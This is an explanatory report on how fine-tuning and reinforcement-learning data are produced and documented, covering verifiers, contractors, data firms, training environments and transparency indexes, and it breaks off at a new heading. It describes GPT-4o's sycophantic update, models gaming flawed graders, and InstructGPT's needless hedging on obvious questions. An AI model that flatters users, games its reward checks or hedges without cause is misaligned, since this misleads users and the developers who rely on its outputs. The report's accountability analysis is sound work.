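For some tasks, a program can check the answer. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run the model's solution on inputs with known answers, such as checking that a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number.

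*ReSyn* (2026) sets out the training loop:

1. The training program picks a question Q and the model writes several answers, a₁ to a_G, where G is the number of answers.
2. A verifier V, the checking program, gives each answer aᵢ a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

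A common version called GRPO compares each answer with the average for its group. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, and those differences (usually rescaled) determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

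When no program can check an answer, another model can grade it against a list of criteria. Lambert reprints a list of ten criteria for grading responses to a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion is that the response contains exactly five artefacts, which is easy to check, but another is that the language is engaging, which depends on the grading model's judgement.

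With either kind of grader, the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring them, and the model generates the answers it learns from. Those answers change as the model changes, and are lost unless someone logs them. The developer may also reuse the same tasks hundreds or thousands of times, far more often than in supervised fine-tuning. A list of tasks therefore reveals less about what shaped the model than a file of demonstrations would. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of ways to detect training data, trained a version of Ai2's Olmo 3 and logged which prompts had produced a difference in rewards. Without such a log, an investigator can't tell which tasks changed the model and which were too easy or too hard to affect it.

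Tasks can be elaborate. In *UI-Mate* (2026), which trained a model to operate computer programs, each task needs an instruction, a software environment, a starting state, an example of a finished state and a program that checks the result. The checker must give 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished one. A checker can pass this test without measuring what the instruction asked for, so the researchers test and repair the checkers separately.

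A model can learn bad habits from mistakes in its grader. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a set of tasks about finding faults in AI training jobs. An early version accidentally gave away the answers in its prompts, and a simple program that looked for keywords got a perfect score. After the researchers fixed the tasks, the same program scored 0.296. A model trained on the early version could have gotten a perfect score without learning to find faults. An investigator would need the exact version of the tasks and the grader to discover that a year later. The researchers published both, along with the code that generates the tasks.

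Other checks leave useful records. According to *Train What You Deploy* (2026), 6.9% of the tasks in a set used to train a commercial coding model were invalid, mostly because they failed a test of their starting conditions. The team keeps a fixed list of valid tasks. It also adds the grading program only after the model has finished, then deletes it, so the model can't cheat by reading the test.

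Companies usually keep all this private. Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model by reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own coding tool, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for the previous version. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that the company disclosed neither its fine-tuning data nor the model that generated the tasks. The same is presumably true of most downstream developers, since Microsoft's hosted service offers reinforcement learning alongside supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

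Developers often combine these methods, and the order matters too. The Chinese company DeepSeek first fine-tuned its R1 model on thousands of written examples and then used reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It next had the model generate many answers and combined the best with other material, which gave it about 800,000 examples for another round of supervised fine-tuning, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. A final round of reinforcement learning followed. Many of those examples came from an intermediate version of the model, so a full account of the data has to include that version.

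Saved copies from each stage can show where a behaviour came from. The team behind *Tulu 3* (2024), an open set of models and training data, released its datasets and a checkpoint after each of its three stages. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| After this stage | Average score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.6 | 93.1 |
| DPO | 64.7 | 87.2 |
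| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 65.1 | 85.5 |

Someone with only the final model would see a safety score of 85.5 but couldn't tell that it had been higher, or that most of the drop came during DPO. Few developers release these intermediate checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how post-training changes a model's use of its knowledge. It could follow the change stage by stage only in OLMo and Apertus models, whose developers had published the checkpoints.

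### Few-shot prompting

A few-shot prompt for the bank might look like this:

```
Sort each complaint into one of these teams: cards, mortgages, fraud, branches.

"I cancelled a hotel booking and they won't refund my card." -> cards
"Money went to a company I have never heard of." -> fraud
"Your High Street office closed an hour early." -> branches
"A restaurant charged me twice for one meal." ->
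```

The model continues the text, and the most likely next word is "cards". It calculates that probability the same way it does during supervised fine-tuning, but its weights don't change afterwards.

Researchers only partly understand why few-shot prompting works. Brown and colleagues suggested that pre-training text contains many repeated patterns, such as lists and tables, and that predicting them teaches a model to pick up a pattern from its input. They tested this with artificial tasks, including one where GPT-3 had to remove random symbols from a word. Accuracy rose as they added examples, and rose faster in larger models.

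"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in pre-training. GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. That could be learning, or the model could be recognising a familiar exercise that happens to contain a new word. For the bank, recognition may be enough to tell fraud from a card dispute. If the bank had an arbitrary rule, such as sending every complaint about a hotel to the branches team, the model would have to learn that rule from the prompt.

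The record is the prompt itself. An investigator can read it in full a year later if the bank or its software supplier has kept dated versions. The investigator would also need to know which model was running, since another model might respond to the same prompt differently.

### Choosing between them

| | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | As few as one example | At least 10 on some hosted services, often thousands |
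| Cost | No training, but every request includes the examples | A training run first, then shorter requests |
| How long it lasts | The text can move to a new model, perhaps with changes | The tuned weights work only with the model they came from |
| Undoing it | Delete the examples | Return to the original weights or remove the adapter |
| Correcting one bad example | Edit one line | Usually train again |

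The cost of prompting grows with use. If the bank includes 20 examples of 100 tokens each, it adds 2,000 tokens to every request, or 6 million a week for 3,000 complaints. Fine-tuning can remove most of those tokens. OpenAI reports that the job site Indeed shortened its prompts by 80% this way and went from sending fewer than a million messages a month to about 20 million. Microsoft reports in its guide that fine-tuning cut running costs by 30% to 50% and raised accuracy from 70–80% to 88–95%. OpenAI and Microsoft both sell fine-tuning, so these are probably favourable cases.

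Fine-tuning can also be more accurate when the examples are good. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3 worked considerably better than few-shot prompting. But mistakes in the examples are harder to remove. If a clerk labelled a fraud report as a mortgage complaint, the bank can delete that example from a prompt in seconds. It can delete the example from a training file just as quickly, but a model already tuned on it will still reflect the mistake.

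### Why nobody can read the data in the weights

That difference comes from the way training changes a weight. Each step adds a small adjustment, so the final value is the starting value plus the sum of the adjustments. Suppose one complaint raises a weight by 3 units and another lowers it by 1. The weight rises by 2, just as it would if two other complaints had each raised it by 1, so nobody can tell from the final value which pair produced it. In a real run, thousands of examples affect millions of weights, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it. Even if the investigator has the original weights and can calculate exactly how much each one changed, they can't separate those changes into the effects of individual complaints.

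Researchers can still sometimes recover parts of a model's training text by choosing inputs that get the model to reproduce them. But they have to run the model and interpret its output, and they can't assume that they have found everything.

The examples in a prompt, by contrast, are in plain text. An investigator who finds a mislabelled complaint among them can remove it, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. The investigator still needs the whole input, including any instructions that the original developer added and the bank may never have seen.

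## What data go into fine-tuning, and who produces them?

The bank's 5,000 complaints came from its customers, and its staff labelled each one by sending it to a team. Original developers get post-training data from more sources. They pay people to write and compare answers, collect records from their own products, have other models generate text, and buy tasks that a program can grade. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asks companies separately about usage data, newly made human data and synthetic data.

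InstructGPT is still a good first example because OpenAI disclosed who produced its fine-tuning data, how it chose those people and what it told them to do.

### Written demonstrations

One sample prompt published by Ouyang and colleagues asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A contractor writes the five ideas to turn the prompt into a demonstration for the model to imitate. The contractor decides whether to suggest resigning and how cheerful to sound.

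OpenAI hired its 40 or so contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged passages that might provoke strong feelings, ranked answers by quality, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers did the same flagging and ranking themselves and looked for about 75% agreement with their own choices, plus an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They also asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge, since the law prevented them from hiring by demographic group. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, and the process favored candidates who already shared their idea of a good answer.

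The prompts matter as much as the answers. At first the contractors wrote the prompts, because people using the original GPT-3 seldom typed instructions. They made up some tasks freely and based others on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Most later prompts came from people trying out early versions of the fine-tuned model. The researchers accepted at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered out personal information. More than 96% of the resulting dataset was in English. In the set used for comparisons, 45.6% of users' prompts asked the model to generate text and only 3.5% asked it to classify something, so tasks like the bank's were rare.

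### Comparisons between answers

A screenshot of the contractors' labelling tool shows what a preference record contains. In this example, the model has written several summaries of a news article about parrots. The contractor rates each summary from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gives harmful advice or expresses a moral judgement. The contractor then ranks the summaries from best to worst.

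Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,000 prompts must therefore have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random between two answers. This may be close to the best anyone can expect from this kind of task, since researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time.

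### Why preference data carry value judgements

OpenAI gave contractors written instructions for choosing the better of two answers. The instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained what to do when these conflicted. Contractors labelling the training data had to put helpfulness first. For the final tests, OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead because, Ouyang and colleagues write, that was what they really cared about. They list the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

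Some instructions were much more specific. Contractors weren't to assume that "football" means the American game. An answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. In close calls, contractors were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. That rule makes sense for a commercial product, but it might work poorly for a model that helps people write satire or argue about politics.

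Instructions can also have unintended effects. InstructGPT's researchers told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. When someone asked the model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to know, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspect that the contractors preferred cautious answers, the reward model learned this preference, and reinforcement learning then spread it to questions with obvious answers.

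The contractors' backgrounds matter too. Of the nineteen who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. The contractors judged answers to prompts from OpenAI's early customers. For most of the project, OpenAI chose those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards people in the company's networks. The contractors couldn't see what a customer planned to do with an answer, and when they were unsure, they asked the researchers in a shared chat room. The finished data therefore mixed the preferences of the contractors, the researchers and the customers, and nobody can separate them by reading the pairs.

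Training then hides much of the disagreement. Suppose 100 people compare two draft replies to a bank complaint, and 73 prefer the short draft while 27 prefer the longer one with a full apology. The reward model fits these choices best by giving the short draft a 73% chance of winning, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means a reward about 1.0 higher. The minority still counts at this point, because a larger majority would have produced a bigger difference. But reinforcement learning favors answers with high rewards, and the short draft always has the higher reward. The penalty for moving away from the starting model does little to prevent this. InstructGPT set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.02, at which the ideal trained model would multiply the odds of the short draft over the long one by e^(1.0/0.02), or about 5 × 10²¹. Real training stops far short of this but pushes in the same direction,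 so a 73–27 split among people can become close to 100–0 in the model's answers.

The pairs don't show who the 27 were. They might be spread randomly across the group, or include every older customer in it. The problem was worse for InstructGPT because OpenAI, to save money, usually had only one contractor label each comparison, which left no record of disagreement on those comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target, and suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when an answer affects that group.

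The InstructGPT researchers tested whether the model had learned only the preferences of the contractors who produced its training data. They hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, and used none of its work for training. Members of this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened contractors did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened contractors. The researchers also divided the screened contractors into five groups, trained reward models on data from four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6%.

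This is good evidence that the preferences weren't peculiar to a few individuals. But both groups came through Upwork and Scale AI, so it is weak evidence about anyone outside that labour market. A model could satisfy everyone in both groups and still annoy people over 65 or people who don't speak English.

### Models as writers and judges

Much of this work no longer requires a person to produce each record. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company fine-tunes ChatGPT's models on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", but doesn't give the proportions.

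A synthetic record can look exactly like one written by a human. If the bank had too few complaints about its new savings account, it could use a large model to invent 1,000 of them and label each with the team that should handle it. One might read "The app shows 3.1% but your leaflet promised 4%", with the label "branches". The bank would choose the generating model, the prompt and any rules for discarding bad examples, and each choice could affect the sorter. If the large model writes only calm, grammatical complaints, the sorter may struggle with angry, ungrammatical ones.

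In that example the large model supplies both the complaint and the answer. In the simplest form of distillation, the bank might instead train a small, cheap model on real complaints and the large model's answers to them. The small model would learn the large model's mistakes along with its skill. If the large model sent every disputed hotel charge to the fraud team, the small model would too, even though nobody at the bank had chosen that rule.

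Models have also judged outputs in place of humans since InstructGPT, whose reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as often as another contractor would have agreed with that choice. The reward model made judging much cheaper, but it also meant that InstructGPT's final stage of training depended on predictions of what the contractors would prefer.

More recently, developers have paid professionals to write criteria that a model or program can apply. The Verge and New York magazine explain why in a feature excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Training on human grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Coding was the exception, because a computer can check whether a program works. AI companies then tried to create similar tests for other jobs, such as financial analysis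 and advertising.

For a model that drafts the bank's replies, one such record might contain a complaint about a double charge and this checklist:

- The reply confirms that the bank will refund the second charge (4 points).
- It gives a date by which the money will arrive (3 points).
- It doesn't blame the restaurant without evidence (2 points).
- It apologises once (1 point).

A grading model scores each draft against the checklist, and the total becomes the reward. The checklist is a better record than a preference pair because an investigator can read what its author wanted. But it depends just as much on value judgements. For example, someone decided that a date was worth three times as much as an apology, and a customer might weigh them differently.

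Some criteria are very hard to write. One job advertisement was for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor" who could explain a joke in clear, logical language.

### The firms that supply the people

Most of these professionals work through a few data companies, usually as contractors. Surge AI, Scale AI, Mercor and Turing are among the best known. Surge had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024, according to Dataconomy (2025). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts Surge's valuation at $25 billion, Mercor's at $10 billion and Turing's at $2.2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients of Mercor, which says around 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees.

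These firms recruit far beyond law and finance. The listings that beSpacific reprints include jobs for chefs, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks. The firms also want journalists because, as the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* points out, editors judge whether a text is clear and accurate.

Reported pay varies widely. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg article, reports $20 to $185 an hour at Mercor and up to $1,000 at Surge for start-up chief executives and venture capitalists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares platforms' median advertised rates for jobs open to US residents. On December 4, 2026,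 the median for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge and $24 at Volga Partners.

Those are advertised hourly rates, and it is hard to infer income from them when the hours are uncertain. According to the Bloomberg article, Mercor pays its professionals more than $1.5 million a day in total, which is roughly $350 a week each for 30,000 people. The two figures come from different reports, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that most people on the platform either work few hours or earn much less than the advertised rates.

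Workers' own accounts are consistent with this. A screenwriter excerpted by Longreads (2026) was hired to write checklists, and then dropped, by seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Each dismissal came without warning or explanation, and the project's chat channel and documents disappeared immediately. By contrast, all 19 InstructGPT contractors surveyed found the instructions clear, and about nine in ten thought the pay was fair. But OpenAI ran that survey itself and worked directly with the contractors throughout the project.

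The change affects the data as well as the workers. The InstructGPT contractors could ask the researchers what an instruction meant. Katya, a worker in the Verge feature, joined a project where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists. She wasn't told whose AI she was training, according to the quotation in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*. Even if she remembered all the answers she wrote, she couldn't tell an investigator which model was trained on them.

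### The trade in training environments

In reinforcement learning, a model practises using software in an environment, which a speaker at the AI Engineer conference defined as "a task plus a world". For example, the world might be a copy of a food-delivery site, and the task might be to order two vegetarian pizzas for less than $30. A grading program then checks the order in the copy's database and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

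Whoever writes the grader decides what the model is rewarded for. If the program checks the pizzas but not the price, training doesn't reward the model for staying under $30. If it doesn't check the rest of the site, a model that also signs the customer up for a subscription still gets full marks.

Developers buy many of these environments. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling them. Some of these companies hire programmers overseas to imitate sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, and charge about $20,000 for each copy. OpenAI has bought hundreds for its ChatGPT agent. At that price, 300 sites would cost about $6 million. By comparison, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

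For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, but office tasks are now growing quickly, including work in spreadsheets and in Salesforce, a program for managing customers. The interviewees' main worries included models tricking the grader and the difficulty of producing more tasks without lowering their quality. Data companies are also starting to build environments. Surge has set up a unit to do so, and the same firm may now supply both the experts who judge answers and the software in which a model practises.

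### Usage data and the GPT-4o update

A product's own users are the cheapest source of ratings. A usage record might contain a message from someone who plans to leave a steady job and sell candles, a reply calling the plan inspired, and a click on the thumbs-up button. Unlike a contractor, the user has no written instructions, usually sees only one answer, and in this case is rating praise of their own plan.

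In April 2025 OpenAI found that such clicks can help make a model try too hard to please. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since its launch a year earlier, and it released another on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

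OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring how people used the model and what they thought of it. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29. It blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of training, but not that this update had used them in a new way.

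OpenAI described the changes in its second explanation, on May 2. It had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

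An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer gets the higher reward. If ratings make up 40% of the reward, the honest answer gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60, so training now rewards flattery even though the main signal hasn't changed. With these numbers, the switch happens when ratings pass a third of the total, so a small change in weighting could have a large effect. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.

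The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release. But none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery was likely to pass. Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

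OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had too little detail. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, Simon Willison welcomed the company's second explanation, having found the first "relatively thin", and compared it to a good report on a technical outage.

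Users had noticed the flattery, and their complaints helped get the update withdrawn. But they couldn't have discovered the new reward signal by talking to the model. They learned of it because OpenAI chose to publish a second explanation, which nobody outside the company could check without the ratings, the weights or the test results.

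## Are fine-tuning data less documented than pre-training data?

Most large companies disclose very little about either their pre-training or their fine-tuning data, and those that describe both often say more about the fine-tuning. The public evidence therefore doesn't support the common assumption that original developers document their fine-tuning data less well. But when a company keeps its data secret, outsiders probably have fewer other ways to find out what was in the fine-tuning data than in the pre-training data.

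All of this evidence is about what companies publish, and a company can keep excellent records privately. A lab that buys demonstrations from a contractor presumably has a contract, a set of instructions and an invoice, which may be more than it has for any particular web page. But nobody outside the labs seems to have compared the labs' private records of fine-tuning and pre-training data.

### What companies disclosed in 2025

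The broadest evidence comes from the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Wan and colleagues scored 13 original developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024.

Part of that fall reflects a stricter test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. In earlier years, a company could earn a point for saying vaguely what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in post-training. Companies also cooperated less. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 74% of the companies they contacted in 2024 submitted a report, compared with 30% in 2025. The researchers compiled reports for six of the companies that didn't submit one, and those reports scored about half as high as the ones companies wrote.

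Still, some of the decline is real. Seven of the nine companies that were scored in both years did worse in the second, and some stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that it had trained a model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its newer model.

Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company then saw its results and could supply more information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which their makers have since replaced.

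Twelve of the indicators cover how a company acquired its data. Another five cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any outsider has access to the data, and whether an outsider could reassemble them. The table shows the published percentages for these two groups, converted into points.

| Company | Overall score (of 100) | Acquiring the data (of 12) | Properties of the data (of 5) |
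|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

IBM, Writer and AI21, which sell mainly to businesses, earned 30 of the 48 points awarded for data acquisition. The other ten companies, which make most of the best-known models, earned 18 of a possible 120. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about a model because they take on some of its risks.

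The Index doesn't separate pre-training data from post-training data, but its indicators on public datasets, web crawling, licensed data and licence payments mainly concern pre-training. Its indicators on new human-made data, the instructions given to the people who made it, and their pay and working conditions mainly concern post-training. Usage data and synthetic data can serve either purpose.

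IBM and AI21 earned every point for human-made, usage and synthetic data. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned none, and OpenAI earned at most one. Meta published its instructions for creating data for an earlier model but not for Llama 4. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they used. So at least two of the 13 companies, and probably no more than seven, earned the point for naming their sources of human-made data. SOMO found almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI, so an outsider could hardly guess which ones the developers left unnamed.

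Companies were no better at disclosing the data that mostly goes into pre-training. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals between AI companies and publishers.

Earlier editions of the Index also found gaps on both sides, starting with low scores for data and data labour in 2023. The abstract of *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) lists copyright status, data access and data labour among the lasting gaps. Companies disclosed more about labour in 2024, but in several cases the disclosure was that they hadn't used any human labour to create their training data.

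Companies are more open about the purpose of post-training than about the data they use for it. In 2025, seven of the 13 companies listed the abilities they had trained for, and eight listed the safety measures they had added. Someone investigating a model's refusal to answer a medical question might learn that its developer had trained it to avoid certain health advice, but not who wrote the examples or what instructions the writers had.

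### What a company can say to earn a point

The value of a point on the Index varies a lot. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs the Index with researchers elsewhere, publishes each company's answers. Its *AI21 Transparency Report*, about a model called Jamba 1.6, contains some of the most informative answers.

AI21 says that its own annotation team in Israel produced all its new human-made data, and that team members earn between $60,000 and $150,000 a year. They rate the model's answers for problems such as political bias, conspiracy theories, contradictions and out-of-date facts. When an answer gets a low rating, they write a better one for the next round of training. They also compare each updated model with the previous version.

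The company is similarly specific about its synthetic data. An older model, Jamba 1.5, generated examples for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. An early checkpoint of Jamba 1.6 generated pairs of answers for people to choose between. If Jamba 1.6 behaved oddly, an investigator would know to check whether Jamba 1.5 behaved the same way.

AI21 describes its public datasets in much less detail. It lists a filtered version of Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), Wikipedia, a collection of books called BookCorpus, and "arxiv/stackexchange", but doesn't say how much text came from each. When asked for the size of the dataset, AI21 gave the number of parameters in the model instead, which earned no points. It also earned no points for reporting that 80% of its text was in English and 20% was "Unknown", because it didn't explain how its language classifier worked.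 So AI21 describes its post-training data better than its pre-training data, though it still omits details such as the number of demonstrations or comparisons.

Other points reveal almost nothing, so a company's score can overstate how much outsiders learn about its data. AI21 earned the point for payments to licensed sources by saying that its contracts forbid it to disclose them. It earned the point for labour practices without describing any protections for workers. Under the rules, a company could also have earned that point by saying it didn't know how its data workers were treated. The researchers allow this because they want to find out which facts a developer doesn't have, so that someone can ask its suppliers.

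Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company a point for explaining how it acquires data, based on a single passage in the system card (a long safety report) for Claude 4. The passage lists public web pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from data-labelling services and paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to this use, and data Anthropic generated itself. Because the list covers all of training, a reader can't tell whether the users' conversations went into pre-training or post-training. The list also doesn't include the number of conversations.

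### How well open models document pre-training

A newer study, *What Carries Forward?* (2026), covers only pre-training. Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the Index's indicators to 41 releases from 17 model families, using documents available by the end of August 2026. They included only models whose weights anyone can download, which excludes closed models such as GPT or Claude.

For 14 of the releases, the developers had also published training code and either the training data or enough information to reproduce them. These releases averaged 16.07 points out of 24. The other 27, for which developers had published little beyond the weights and a report, averaged 5.19. The gap is partly a result of the study's design, because publishing code and data earns a release points and also places it in the more open group.

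Developers gave the size of the pre-training dataset for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, but explained how they had acquired the data for only five and met the standard for naming public datasets for only one. No release included an adequate breakdown of the data by subject. Most users of downloadable models can therefore usually find out how many trillion tokens a model learned from, but not what most of those tokens were.

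Newer releases are often documented less well than older ones. Islam and Zaman compared each release with the one before it in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. In its report on the first Llama model, Meta named the sources of the training text and gave the share from each. For Llama 3.1, Meta explained more about how it had cleaned the data but gave shares only for broad categories.

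An unchanged score can also hide losses. Ai2's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17. For OLMo 3, Ai2 gave more detail about web crawling, subject matter and hardware, but lost points on how much computing the final training run used, who supplied it, and which models OLMo 3 depended on.

ChatGPT drafted the scores, and Islam and Zaman both checked every entry. The second checker could see the existing scores, so the study doesn't measure how often two independent readers would agree. A release with several versions earned a point if the documents for any one version met the standard, which probably makes the scores slightly too high.

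The researchers deliberately excluded post-training, so their results can't show whether developers disclose more or less about it. Nobody seems to have scored post-training data in the same way across as many releases. But the common claim assumes that developers document pre-training reasonably well, and the study undermines that assumption, because the average score was only 5.19 out of 24, or 22%.

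### Comparing both stages of the same model

A fairer test compares what the public can learn about both kinds of data for the same model, as the table does for six models from 2022 to 2026. The fine-tuning data are post-training data for four of the models, and downstream fine-tuning data for Tulu 3 and Thomson, because another organisation did the pre-training.

| Model | Pre-training data | Fine-tuning data | Better described |
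|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022), based on GPT-3 | Five sources with their shares, but two are unidentified collections of books | Number of prompts at each stage; how OpenAI chose its contractors and what it told them to do | Fine-tuning |
| Tulu 3 (Ai2, 2024), based on Meta's Llama 3.1 | Shares for broad categories, but not for named sources | The datasets themselves | Fine-tuning |
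| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Total size, but little about sources | The order of the stages and an approximate number of examples, but not the examples | About equal |
| Jamba 1.6 (AI21, 2025) | Some named sources, but no size or shares | Who judged the answers, what they looked for and which models generated examples | Fine-tuning |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | One list of sources for all of training, with no sizes | The same list, plus the names of some training methods | Neither |
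| Thomson (Thomson Reuters, 2026), based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 | Alibaba's data, over which Thomson Reuters had no control | Size and make-up of the added text; who wrote the checklists and compared answers | Fine-tuning |

Developers or researchers described the fine-tuning data better than the pre-training data for four of the six models, and the pre-training data better for none. These six models aren't a representative sample. InstructGPT and Tulu 3 were research projects about fine-tuning, so their teams explained it in detail. The teams behind Tulu 3 and Thomson could also describe their own fine-tuning more easily than another company's pre-training.

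Anthropic's description of Claude 4 is probably the best guide to what the biggest closed developers publish. Anthropic says on its website that it pre-trained Claude 4 on "large, diverse datasets", then used human feedback, a method called Constitutional AI (in which the model learns from a written set of principles) and training in selected character traits. The description is slightly more informative about post-training, because it names the methods. But it doesn't give the number of examples for either stage, so an investigator would have little to work with on either.

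OpenAI described its fine-tuning data well in 2022, which shows that its later omissions were a choice and not a result of the data being too complicated to describe. The InstructGPT paper would probably have earned at least two of the Index's points for human-made data, because it named the suppliers of its contractors and published the contractors' instructions. Three years later, o3 earned only one of the 12 points for how OpenAI acquired its data.

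Pre-training and fine-tuning data remain hard to compare, as a more recent document shows. In July 2026, Anthropic published a summary of the training data for a newer model, Claude Opus 5, a day after releasing it. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gives the summary's general information a transparency score of 71%. This is progress, since the lab could find no summary for Claude Opus 4.1, released a year earlier (AIAL's *Claude Opus 4.1*). But the lab's scoring uses headings such as public data, private data and scraped data, which sort the material by source rather than by use. "Private data" could therefore cover both a newspaper archive used for pre-training and 10,000 lawyers' answers used for fine-tuning.

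### What an audit of public fine-tuning datasets found

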